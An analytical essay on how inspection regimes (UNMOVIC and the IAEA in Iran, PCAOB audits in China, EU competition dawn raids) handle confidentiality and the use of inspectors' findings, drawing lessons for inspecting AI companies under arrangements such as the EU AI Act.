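In December 1999, Security Council Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). According to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC* page, the commission's staff worked for the UN, not for the governments that had nominated them. Iraqi oil exports funded the commission, and its chairman had to consult a College of Commissioners.

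Under the organisational plan that the Security Council later approved, governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would get none back. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*, the two sides could still talk to clarify a tip, but "the flow of intelligence must be one-way only." Staff had to keep what they learned confidential and could not take instructions from any government.

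Such a rule is hard to enforce, since a conversation meant to clarify a tip can reveal what the inspector has found. Governments may also offer less intelligence if they get nothing back. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's first chairman and a former head of the IAEA, said that governments would withhold their best information from inspectors who could not keep it secure. Confidentiality therefore mattered to these governments as well as to Iraq.

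The UN lost knowledge when UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM. UNMOVIC encouraged former UNSCOM staff to apply, but de Messieres reports that Blix was resisting pressure from Security Council members to keep experienced specialists out in order to placate Iraq. The long gap in inspections also left knowledge out of date. Blix told the Arms Control Association, in *Anticipating Inspections*, that his teams would first have to set new baselines by comparing each site with what UNSCOM had seen there in December 1998.

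The resolution offered to suspend sanctions in return for cooperation, but Iraq still refused to admit UNMOVIC's inspectors for nearly three years, as Blix reminded the Security Council in a statement that 1 Earth Media reposted. Iraq let them in during late 2002, when the United States was threatening war. By late January 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites, and Blix reported that Iraq had given access everywhere, promptly in all but one case. The threat of invasion probably did more than the staffing rules to secure that access. The reforms may have made it easier for other governments to support the inspections, but the invasion in March 2003 cut the inspections short.

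### What the IAEA owes Iran

UNMOVIC copied the IAEA's approach to staffing. Blix contrasted UNSCOM's confrontational style with that of the IAEA's safeguards department, whose 600 long-term international civil servants checked that countries had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Iran has nevertheless accused the IAEA of much the same thing that Iraq accused UNSCOM of.

Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, contains the agency's standard promise of confidentiality. The agency must take every precaution to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information. It may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person. The two main exceptions are staff who need the information for safeguards work and the agency's Board of Governors, which may receive it to the extent that the agency's task requires. The agency's statute also forbids staff to disclose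 confidential information they learn through their jobs.

The exception for the board is important because 35 countries sit on it, including the United States. A report on whether Iran is complying will therefore reach Iran's opponents even if every inspector follows the rules, and it may later become public. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which the board later released to the public, gives the size of Iran's uranium stockpile at each level of enrichment and names a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored the most highly enriched material. These facts bear directly on compliance, but they would also interest anyone planning an air strike.

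On 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined on 22 June. Iran accused the agency of giving away information that had made the Israeli attack possible, according to Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025). IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information* reports that Iran's mission in Vienna has also objected to Director General Rafael Grossi publicly discussing where Iran keeps nuclear material, calling his remarks an unauthorised disclosure.

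The claim that agency information guided the strikes remains an allegation. Israel had its own sources and had given the agency intelligence about suspected Iranian sites. Ten days before the attack, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna also protested, in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that the agency's latest findings relied on material from an enemy that was assassinating Iranian scientists. A one-way rule would not answer this complaint, because it would still let the agency receive such material.

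On 14 May 2025, two IAEA inspectors at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, mistakenly took to Vienna some pages of a document describing the inside of the building. The agency's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), discusses this incident but not the more serious charge that the agency helped Israel. In it, Grossi says that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that the agency returned them on 26 May. American aircraft bombed Fordow less than four weeks later. In August Iran withdrew its acceptance of the two inspectors, as its agreement allows. The agency regretted the mistake but denied any breach of confidentiality, and called the loss of two experienced people unjustified.

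Secrets had also leaked from the inspectors to an inspected state. Grossi said in June 2025 that Iran had obtained and analysed confidential agency documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). A state that reads the inspectors' files can learn what they suspect and prepare for inspections.

### Access after the strikes

The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its staff for their safety. On 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions were met. In August Iran proposed that the agency request visits to undamaged sites case by case, and that the two sides negotiate over the damaged sites after Iran had reported on them. The agency offered to take account of Iran's security concerns but insisted that no state may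 suspend its safeguards agreement.

Iran and the IAEA reached a compromise in Cairo on 9 September 2025, and inspectors returned to undamaged sites under a special procedure. By February 2026 they had visited each of these sites at least once, except for a power plant still under construction, Newsday reported. Iran kept them out of the bombed sites, and Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, cited contamination, danger to staff and the threat of another attack as the reasons. The board passed a resolution the day he spoke pressing Iran to comply, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement in response.

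New American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. Since then inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power station, in June and September, although by the agency's count the 2025 attacks left 13 declared facilities undamaged. The agency cannot say where Iran's enriched uranium is. Its last estimate, for June 2025, included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors should check this material every month. The agency also does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit for the first time on the day the bombing started.

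In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to keep its work confidential. The Associated Press reported this in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), citing a confidential agency report its journalists had seen. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

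Fear of leaks is only one possible reason for the refusals. Iran had already cut back inspections in February 2021, after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, and the board's finding against Iran concerned undeclared material and sites. Iran may also want to hide what remains of its uranium.

### Why belief matters more than the rule

A simple calculation shows how a use limit can fail even if inspectors obey it. Suppose the inspected party expects to lose L if an enemy or rival gets hold of the findings, thinks the chance of this is q, and expects to pay a penalty R for refusing entry. Leaving other costs aside, it will admit inspectors only if

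qL < R

A use limit helps by lowering q, the inspected party's own estimate of the chance of a leak, which may be far from the true risk. If an AI company would lose $2 billion from the leak of a training method and faces a $100 million fine for shutting inspectors out, it will refuse inspection whenever it puts the chance of a leak above 5%. When the loss L is an air strike, even a very small q may be enough to make the inspected party refuse.

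This fits the pattern of access in Iran before February 2026. The same agency, under the same rules, could enter some sites but not others. The attackers could learn what had survived from a report on a bombed plant, but would learn little from one on Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel. The pattern fits equally well with Iran hiding uranium at the damaged sites, so it cannot show which motive mattered more.

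The inspected party also has trouble checking whether anyone has broken a limit on how findings are used. It can watch an inspector walk past a covered screen but not what happens to her notes in Vienna or Washington, so it judges by what it can see, such as who pays her and where she will work next. UNSCOM did badly by these measures. The IAEA did better but still lost Iran's trust, partly because its reports go to Iran's opponents. Putting inspectors on an international payroll removes one reason for suspicion but doesn't change who receives the reports.

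An AI inspectorate would be tempted to borrow staff, as UNSCOM did. Given the salaries Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, AI companies and intelligence agencies would be the quickest source of qualified people, but the inspected lab would assume that borrowed inspectors still worked for their old employers. Employing inspectors directly and for long terms would help, though the inspectorate would start more slowly and probably have less expertise. It could also tell member governments whether a compute site complied without giving them the site's layout or chip count, although a government deciding whether to punish a violation will want to see the evidence.

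## American audit inspectors in China: access to files that may hold state secrets

Since 2022, American officials have been reading Chinese audit files that Beijing had withheld for more than a decade, saying they might contain state secrets. The officials work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the US Congress created to oversee the audits of public companies. The PCAOB inspects accounting firms, not the companies that hire them. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions because many companies that sell shares in the United States have foreign auditors.

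An inspector checks an auditor's work by reading its work papers, which record what the auditor examined and concluded. Work papers illustrate the bundling problem. To judge whether an auditor tested a company's revenue properly, an inspector may need to read the contracts that produced the revenue, and if the company is state-owned, some of those contracts may be with the army.

### A decade of refusals

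The PCAOB had been trying to inspect firms in mainland China since 2007 without success, according to a 2022 speech by an American official quoted by NetEase. In Hong Kong it inspected a few small firms but lost that access after 2010. Chinese law required companies to keep their business records in China and restricted the transfer of auditors' papers abroad. In a statement quoted in Mondaq's *Integrity of Financial Reporting and Foreign Issuers China Based Issuers*, American regulators complained that the Chinese authorities sometimes invoked state secrecy as well.

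The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) disputed this history. According to Xinhua's *证监会坚决反对将证券监管政治化* (2020), the CSRC had helped the PCAOB with a pilot inspection of one Chinese firm in 2017 and had proposed joint inspections several times since 2019. *Chinese officials say a proposal was sent to US regulators* (Roland, 2020) quotes Chinese officials as saying they had "never prohibited or prevented" firms from giving papers to foreign regulators.

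Much of the dispute was about who would see the audit papers first. Flook's *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* quotes the PCAOB's 2021 finding that the Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing papers before its inspectors could read them. The PCAOB replied that other governments had similar laws and that it had reached workable agreements with more than 20 of them.

An earlier case shows why the order mattered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, demanded papers from Deloitte's Chinese affiliate, which refused, citing secrecy law. According to the National Law Review, the SEC then asked the CSRC for help and waited almost a year before the CSRC handed over scores of documents, along with logs of what it had withheld as state secrets. The SEC could see from the logs that documents were missing, but it could not judge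 whether they really contained state secrets. It accepted the arrangement anyway and dropped its case in January 2014.

WilmerHale's *PCAOB and China Reach Agreement on Sharing Information* describes an early agreement that let the PCAOB obtain papers when investigating a suspected violation. The agreement did not cover routine inspections, which look for problems that nobody has reported. Meanwhile, American investors lost money in accounting frauds at Chinese companies, including the coffee chain Luckin.

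### The threat of delisting

In December 2020 the United States enacted the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the Act, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign government is preventing it from inspecting "completely". If the PCAOB found this three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022.

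The PCAOB made its first finding against China in December 2021. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* reports that it affected 15 accounting firms and more than 160 of their listed clients, which had a combined market value of about $1.5 trillion. If losing an American listing took even 5% off that value, the loss would be $75 billion. The Act thus raised the cost of refusing entry, which is R in the condition qL < R.

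The Chinese government refused access, but the penalty would have fallen on companies and their shareholders, many of them American. The penalty could work only if Beijing cared about those companies' access to American capital, which it apparently did. After the two sides reached a deal, the CSRC said it was hopeful that "delisting can be avoided", as quoted in CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022).

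The PCAOB credits the Act for its access. It is not a neutral judge, since it was also thanking Congress for passing the law, but the sequence of events supports its claim. For years the PCAOB had been willing to negotiate special handling of sensitive papers, as it had with other governments, but China did not agree to terms the PCAOB could use until eight months after the first formal finding. The Chinese offers of joint inspections suggest that Beijing was already looking for a compromise before the Act passed, though on terms that gave its own regulators a larger role.

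### One agreement, two descriptions

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance signed the Statement of Protocol on 26 August 2022. They did not publish it when they signed, and each side issued its own summary of the terms.

According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement, the PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities. CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022) reports that the CSRC stressed reciprocity, stating that each country's regulators may inspect relevant firms in the other. The CSRC also qualified its duty to help. *柳暗花明* (2022), by the lawyers 薛, 吴 and colleagues, summarises its position: the side receiving a request should do its best to assist within what the law allows. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and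 Issues for Congress* suggested that China might still resist some requests, citing the CSRC's emphasis on inspecting a sample of firms and on inspecting auditors rather than their clients.

The American side said that nobody may withhold or redact anything in the audit files for any reason. Inspectors may view a limited set of "restricted data", such as information that identifies individuals, but may keep it only if they need it to support their findings, according to JD Supra's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*. This reduces how much sensitive material inspectors take away without letting China suppress evidence.

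Chinese regulators obtain the audit papers and transfer them to the PCAOB, as Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) explains. Chinese officials can therefore learn which documents interest the Americans, but the agreement gives them no right to remove any.

The two regulators' accounts of interviews differ in a similar way. The PCAOB emphasised its direct access to everyone involved in an audit, and its investigators can bring their own stenographers. The CSRC said that Chinese officials "will take part in and assist in" interviews and testimony. Both statements can be true, but an accountant who lives in China may be less candid about a state-owned client when a Chinese official is in the room.

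The limits on use are weak. The PCAOB may pass information, including restricted data, to the SEC, which may use it "for all purposes, including administrative or civil enforcement actions", according to Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between US PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*. A PCAOB inspector who finds signs of securities fraud while checking an auditor can send the evidence to the SEC, separately from any duty the auditor has to report illegal acts. A chemical weapons inspector who comes across such fraud must leave it alone.

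Hogan Lovells notes that the Chinese summary also mentioned rules on the use of information and special measures to protect data. Che and Zuo (2023), in *中美中概股审计合作中的数据安全研究*, still warn that the inspections could endanger national security by sending important data abroad, where the recipient may pass it on. Their concern resembles Iran's complaint about the IAEA, whose reports also go to governments that Iran distrusts.

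### Testing the promise

The PCAOB tested the agreement before withdrawing its finding against China. A second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), issued that December, describes how the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. The PCAOB deliberately included kinds of audits that China had previously kept closed, such as those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries.

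The inspectors began with five audits and added three during the inspection, one of them after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. The freedom to add audits is valuable because a host that knows the full list in advance can prepare every file on it. The inspectors also asked for documents in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. Separately, PCAOB investigators gave the CSRC a list of witnesses in August and finished taking their testimony on schedule in November.

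The PCAOB reported that the authorities had withheld and redacted nothing. Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022) reports that the PCAOB withdrew its finding on 15 December 2022 and that the CSRC welcomed the decision. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, was more guarded, saying in a statement carried by CCH that China had kept its commitments "at least in 2022".

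The PCAOB published the first inspection reports in May 2023.

| Firm | Audits inspected | Audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG Huazhen | 4 | 4 |
| PwC Hong Kong | 4 | 3 |

A serious deficiency here means the inspectors judged that the auditor had not gathered enough suitable evidence to support its opinion on the company's accounts or financial controls. It does not mean that the accounts were false. CFO Dive reported that the problems included the testing of controls, revenue, goodwill (the premium a company pays when it buys another business) and the auditors' independence. KPMG Huazhen told CNN (2023) that it acknowledged the findings and had taken steps to address them.

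These findings are substantial, but they are weak evidence of how often the two firms get audits wrong. If half of a firm's audits were deficient, four chosen at random would all be deficient one time in sixteen, and the PCAOB instead selects audits where mistakes are more likely or would matter more. It also said the results resembled those of first inspections elsewhere, so they don't show that Chinese auditors are unusually bad. Still, inspectors were able to find serious problems in files that China had called too sensitive to open.

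The PCAOB also uses secrecy to get problems fixed. It leaves weaknesses in a firm's general quality controls out of the public report and publishes them only if the firm fails to correct them within a year. An AI inspectorate could treat a lab's weak security procedures the same way, giving the lab time to fix them before attackers read about them. But a year's delay would be a poor rule for a danger that could hurt people within that time.

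Inspectors can refer their findings to the PCAOB's enforcement staff, who can recommend fines and bar people from future audits. In March 2024 the PCAOB penalised three partners of KPMG in China, according to a headline listed in Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

### Suspicions in 2026

Inspectors still have access, at least formally. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no finding of obstruction currently in effect. The PCAOB must reconsider the question at least once a year and can act sooner, so China can't satisfy the Act by cooperating for only one autumn.

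American officials have nonetheless become more suspicious. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the PCAOB's new members would look into whether China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). An audit firm could avoid inspection by having another firm do the work. In December 2025, a PCAOB release announced sanctions against an American audit firm for violations that included failing to supervise a Chinese firm that had not registered with the board. The case shows how audit work can end up with firms the PCAOB doesn't inspect, though it doesn't show that the Chinese government evaded the agreement.

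In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first such visit by a head of the agency. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met senior Chinese officials in Beijing. Caixin reports that the American side insisted it had not lowered its inspection standards in China. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to sustain the agreement while Washington examines it more closely. The visit shows that both governments still want the arrangement, but it does not establish how complete the files are.

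### What never enters the file

A ban on redaction covers only what is already in the audit file. The CSRC said audit papers generally contain no state secrets, and it pointed to draft rules that made listed companies mainly responsible for information security. Davis Polk inferred that companies would decide whether the material they gave their auditors contained secrets. A company could therefore remove a sensitive contract before the auditor saw it, and the Chinese authorities could hand over the complete file without breaking their promise.

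An inspector can partly check for this. If the missing contract supported a large part of the company's revenue, the auditor would lack evidence for its opinion, which is the kind of deficiency the PCAOB looks for. But the inspector might not be able to tell whether the company had hidden the contract or the auditor had never asked for it. The 3,000 unexplained chips at the imagined compute site leave a similar gap, which an inspector can see but not explain.

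Audit files are also easier to share than much of what an AI inspector would need to see. View-only handling works well for a list of thousands of customers' names, because nobody can memorise it, but it would not protect a training method or a classified workload, because a single look can reveal the secret. Any plan for the United States and China to verify limits on each other's AI would have to deal with such secrets, and either country's willingness to open its audit files is weak evidence that it would open a military data centre.

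The penalty is also harder to copy for AI. A Chinese company whose files are too secret to show can give up its American listing. American investors can then no longer buy its shares on an American exchange, so the PCAOB has less reason to see its audits. An AI company that gave up a foreign market to avoid inspection would still have its chips and could keep training the model that the inspectors wanted to check.

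## European competition raids and the EU AI Act: what may be done with a chance find

An American audit inspector who finds signs of securities fraud may send the information to the SEC, which may use it for any purpose. European competition inspectors, by contrast, may use what they find in a raid only for the purpose of that raid. But if they happen to find signs of a different competition offence, the authorities may open a new investigation into it.

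The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, enforces EU law against cartels and against dominant companies that abuse their position. It can send inspectors to a company's offices without warning, in what lawyers call a dawn raid. It must first adopt an inspection decision, which states the subject and purpose of the inspection and so serves as the inspectors' mandate.

Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003, the law behind these powers, sets out this purpose limitation, with exceptions for cooperation with national competition authorities and courts. A duty of secrecy stops an official from telling outsiders what she has read, while a purpose limitation also restricts what her colleagues may do with it.

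### A lead, but not yet evidence

The main judgment on chance finds is the European Court of Justice's *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989). In October 1983 the Commission raided other companies over a suspected cartel in polypropylene, a plastic. What it learned there led it to suspect similar agreements in PVC and polyethylene, and in January 1987 it inspected the Dutch subsidiary of the chemical company Dow. Dow's representatives assisted the inspectors but protested against the decision and the inspectors' conduct. Dow then sued and asked the court to suspend the inquiry until the Commission had defined the markets and products properly. Dow discovered only after the written stage of the case that the suspicion had come from the 1983 raids.

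Dow argued that the Commission had used the information for a new purpose. The Court agreed that the Commission may use information from an inspection only for the purpose stated in the inspection decision. It said that companies' rights of defence, which let an accused party know and answer the case against it, would be "seriously endangered" if the Commission could rely on evidence unrelated to the subject of the inspection. But the Court ruled against Dow and refused to bar the Commission from opening an inquiry to check or add to information it had come across by chance, if that information pointed to a breach of competition law. It reasoned that such a ban would protect companies more than their rights required and hinder the Commission in enforcing the law.

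A chance find can therefore start a case but cannot serve directly as proof in it. The Commission has to adopt a new decision that names the new suspicion and gather its evidence under that decision. The company then knows what the inspectors are looking for and can challenge the new decision in court. This protects the company less than use immunity would, so a manager who knows of an incriminating memo still has good reason to fear a raid on another subject. The 1983 raids led to such a case. The Commission opened formal proceedings over PVC in March 1988, and according to a later judgment of the European Court of Justice, a lower court annulled the Commission's 1994 decision against PVC producers only in part.

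Dow's case also shows that a find can hurt a company that inspectors have never visited. Papers at an AI lab might similarly expose its cloud supplier or a rival, so a promise to protect the inspected lab would not reassure everyone who deals with it.

The permission to follow up covers only breaches of competition law. If competition inspectors found the finance executive's messages from the imagined compute site, *Dow Benelux* would not authorize them to investigate securities fraud. The judgment does not settle whether they could refer the messages to someone else.

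The more broadly the Commission words its inspection decision, the less the purpose limitation restricts it. The Court required the Commission to state the facts it suspected, but not to define the market precisely, classify the offence legally or say when it took place. The Court criticised the decision against Dow as "drawn up in very general terms" but upheld it. It also let inspectors enter any premises they chose, ask to see inside furniture and look for papers they could not have identified beforehand. If a company resists, the inspectors need help from national authorities, since they may not use force themselves.

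A regulator can weaken the limit by writing a broad mandate, because fewer discoveries will then count as incidental. Wolters Kluwer's *Dawn raids* says that inspection decisions tend to be broad and may cover several markets and kinds of conduct.

### The Deutsche Bahn briefing

In 2011 the Commission suspected Deutsche Bahn, the German railway group, of giving its subsidiaries preferential rebates on electricity for trains. It had also received a complaint about DUSS, a subsidiary that managed some of the group's infrastructure. According to Steptoe's *The fine line between fortuitous discovery and fishing expedition*, the complaint came from a third party and concerned a different sector. The Commission left it out of the inspection decision but told all the inspectors about it just before the raid.

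According to Noerr's *Dawn Raids*, the inspection ran from 29 to 31 March. The inspectors found documents that seemed to support the complaint about DUSS. On 30 March, while they were still on the premises, the Commission adopted a new decision that covered the complaint. A further decision in July allowed them to return for more evidence.

| Date of decision | Suspicion | Outcome in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
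| 14 March 2011 | Preferential rebates on electricity for trains | Stood |
| 30 March 2011 | Discrimination by DUSS | Annulled |
| 14 July 2011 | Discrimination by DUSS (return visit) | Annulled |

Deutsche Bahn did not resist, and its lawyers were present throughout, according to Eurojus' *The appeal judgement in Deutsche Bahn AG (C-583/13P)*. The group later challenged all three decisions and asked for the copied documents back. The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the challenge in 2013. It accepted that the Commission had briefed inspectors for a valid reason, to give them general background, and it treated the DUSS documents as a chance find.

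Deutsche Bahn appealed to the Court of Justice, and Advocate General Nils Wahl gave a non-binding opinion before the judges ruled. He agreed that the Commission need not "turn a blind eye" to evidence it finds purely by coincidence, as Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission dawn raids* quotes him. But he rejected the explanation that the inspectors were told about the complaint as background. He thought the only plausible reason for the briefing was to have them "keep their eyes peeled" for evidence about DUSS. *On dawn raids and the ECJ's Judgment in Deutsche Bahn* (2015), a post on the competition-law blog Chillin'Competition, also quotes his broader argument that inspecting without a valid decision is no different from using a valid decision as cover to search for something else. In his view, the Commission had got round the law, whether deliberately or through negligence.

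The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with him on 18 June 2015. According to its *Judicial Activity 2015* (2016), inspectors should receive all the information that helps them understand the suspected offence, but that information must relate solely to the subject of the inspection decision. The DUSS complaint did not relate to that subject, so the Commission had breached both its duty to state reasons and the company's rights of defence by briefing the inspectors on the complaint and letting them seize documents outside the decision.

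Those two breaches are closely connected. In *Dow Benelux* the Court explained that a company relies on the stated subject and purpose to judge how far it must cooperate. Deutsche Bahn could not make that judgment for DUSS because it did not know the inspectors had a second subject in mind.

The Court annulled the two DUSS decisions, which ordered the follow-up inspections, but the March decision on electricity remained valid. The inspectors had carried out the March inspection irregularly, and under *Dow Benelux* such irregularities do not invalidate the decision that ordered the inspection. The DUSS decisions were annulled because they rested mainly on documents that inspectors had improperly seized, as Lexgo's *Information seized during dawn raids must relate to subject-matter* (2015) explains. Some accounts give the impression that the whole operation was unlawful. JD Supra's summary,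 for instance, opens by calling the dawn raids illegal, though it goes on to specify that the Court annulled the two follow-up inspections.

Deutsche Bahn lost its broader argument that the Commission should have obtained a judge's permission before each inspection. The Court held that judges can protect companies well enough by reviewing the facts and the law afterwards. A post on the blog Chillin'Competition expressed some doubt, because a court can have the power to review a wide range of questions without reviewing them closely.

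Review after the event is also slow. The judgment came more than four years after the raid. The delay does limited damage if the company mainly fears a fine, because a court can still stop the Commission from using the documents. It would do much more damage if an inspector had seen an unpublished training method, because the inspector would still know it.

### Chance or search?

Under the two judgments, the Commission may follow up an incidental discovery if inspectors made it while genuinely looking for material on the subject of the inspection decision, but not if they already had an unrelated suspicion from a briefing and seized documents that fitted it. American courts face a similar question when police find evidence in plain view.

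It is hard to prove what inspectors knew beforehand. In *Deutsche Bahn*, the Commission admitted the briefing and argued that it was legitimate. Other companies will seldom have such clear evidence. A spoken hint on the way to a raid leaves no record, and an official may remember an old complaint without anyone mentioning it. *Deutsche Bahn* gives little guidance on what happens when an official simply remembers, which looks less like a pretext but could lead to the same search.

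A suspicious find doesn't prove much by itself. Suppose that the Commission improperly briefs inspectors before one raid in twenty. Briefed inspectors find documents on the other matter half the time, and unbriefed ones find them by luck in one raid in twenty. When such documents turn up, the chance that someone briefed the inspectors is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.34

So even though a briefing makes the find ten times as likely, about two-thirds of such finds would still be genuine chance finds. These numbers are invented, but they show why a court would want evidence of the briefing or of the search.

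According to JD Supra, companies' lawyers will probably insist on shadowing officials during raids. Shadowing can show which rooms the officials entered and which files they opened, but not why. Search terms reveal more about their reasons. If an inspector searches for the name of a subsidiary that has no connection with the decision, the company has concrete evidence to show a judge.

The rule probably does little to hinder a careful regulator. Chillin'Competition points out that the Commission could have named both suspicions in one decision, or adopted two decisions before the raid. Either way, Deutsche Bahn would have learned about the DUSS complaint only when the inspectors arrived, so the raid would still have been a surprise. The blog also reports, from its author's recent experience, that the Commission had already learned to do this before the Court ruled. That is one lawyer's account,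 but it suggests that the prospect of losing in court can change how officials prepare.

There is some risk that regulators will keep inspectors ignorant of other complaints so that any find really is accidental, though those inspectors will also miss more. Or regulators could write broader inspection decisions, which *Dow Benelux* gives them considerable room to do.

It is harder to tell whether the rule makes companies more cooperative. Dow and Deutsche Bahn both let the inspectors in and fought the case later, but the law requires companies to submit and those that don't are fined, so neither case shows that a company opened its files because it trusted the purpose limitation. The rule does make the inspection more predictable, since a company can tell its staff which requests fall within the decision.

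### What happened to the evidence

The Commission closed the electricity case in 2013 by accepting commitments, a company's binding promises to change its conduct. According to Competition Intelligence's *Court of Justice rules in Deutsche Bahn* (2015), this settlement remained in force after the 2015 judgment because it did not rely on documents from the annulled inspections.

After the annulment, the Commission could no longer rely on what it had gathered under the two DUSS decisions. But it still had the original complaint, and nothing in the Court's reasoning stopped it from using that complaint to adopt a new decision to investigate DUSS.

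Excluding a document from a competition case might prevent the Commission from imposing a fine, but excluding one that showed an AI model was dangerous could expose the public to harm. A court might therefore let a regulator use an improperly obtained document to prevent harm, but not to impose a fine. The courts did not draw this distinction in the competition cases because they did not need to.

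### What the Commission may ask of AI companies

The Commission also enforces the parts of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, that apply to general-purpose AI models, such as the large models behind chatbots. Under Article 91 it can request documents and information from the companies that provide them. If these are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, *Article 92* (European Commission) allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks", meaning EU-wide dangers. It can start with a structured dialogue about the company's own tests and safeguards. A formal request for access must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and state the fines for refusing.

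The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, but the Commission may ask for source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also inspect and alter the state of the system while the model runs, and may ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, or more.

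An AI company must give evaluators much more access than inspectors get under the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules. It must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Evaluators with that much access could easily learn an unpublished training method, so the company has to rely mostly on limits on what they do with it afterwards.

### A secrecy rule with no equivalent of Article 28

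The AI Act's main confidentiality rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets, source code, classified information, national security interests and the conduct of investigations. They may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must keep that data secure and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

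An exception for trade secrets refers to an earlier EU directive, which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Under the OPCW's rules, that motive makes no difference.

Under the procedural regulation, the Commission also may not disclose business secrets it obtains for proceedings that could lead to a fine, unless the rules provide otherwise. A company may have to identify its secrets document by document and justify each claim. If it does not, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it must give the company a week to object and then issue a reasoned decision before disclosing anything.

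None of these provisions is as strict as Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003. They restrict what the Commission collects, how long it keeps it and who else may see it, but they do not expressly forbid the Commission to use what it learned in one AI inquiry for a different one. The deletion rule comes closest, because the Commission cannot use data it has deleted. But the Commission could argue that it needs to keep the data for a long time, since it has five years to impose a fine, investigative steps can restart that period, and it may reopen a closed case if its decision rested on misleading information.

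The regulation's explicit purpose limitation applies to the accused company's outside lawyers and experts, not to the Commission. When the Commission accuses a company, these advisers may see the full file, but they may use the documents only in those proceedings or in related cases under the AI Act. If they take a job with the accused company or a competitor within three years, they must report it and give assurances that they no longer have access to the confidential documents.

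A court might still read a broader limit into the Act. In *Dow Benelux* the Court relied partly on a provision that restricted use and partly on the Commission's duty to state the subject and purpose of an inspection. Article 92 contains a similar duty to state a purpose, and the rights of defence also apply outside competition law. But competition law already had a use restriction, and the Commission could argue that the legislators chose not to copy it. That argument seems stronger on the text, but the procedural regulation is only a few months old and companies cannot yet count on either reading.

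The AI Act's lack of such a limit may be an advantage when the discovery concerns safety. Suppose evaluators are testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks and find that it gives dangerous help with making a pathogen. Under a rule like the one in *Dow Benelux*, the Commission might have to open a new inquiry before it could rely on that finding. Under the AI Act, if the Commission finds an apparent breach of the law and an urgent risk of serious harm, it may order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

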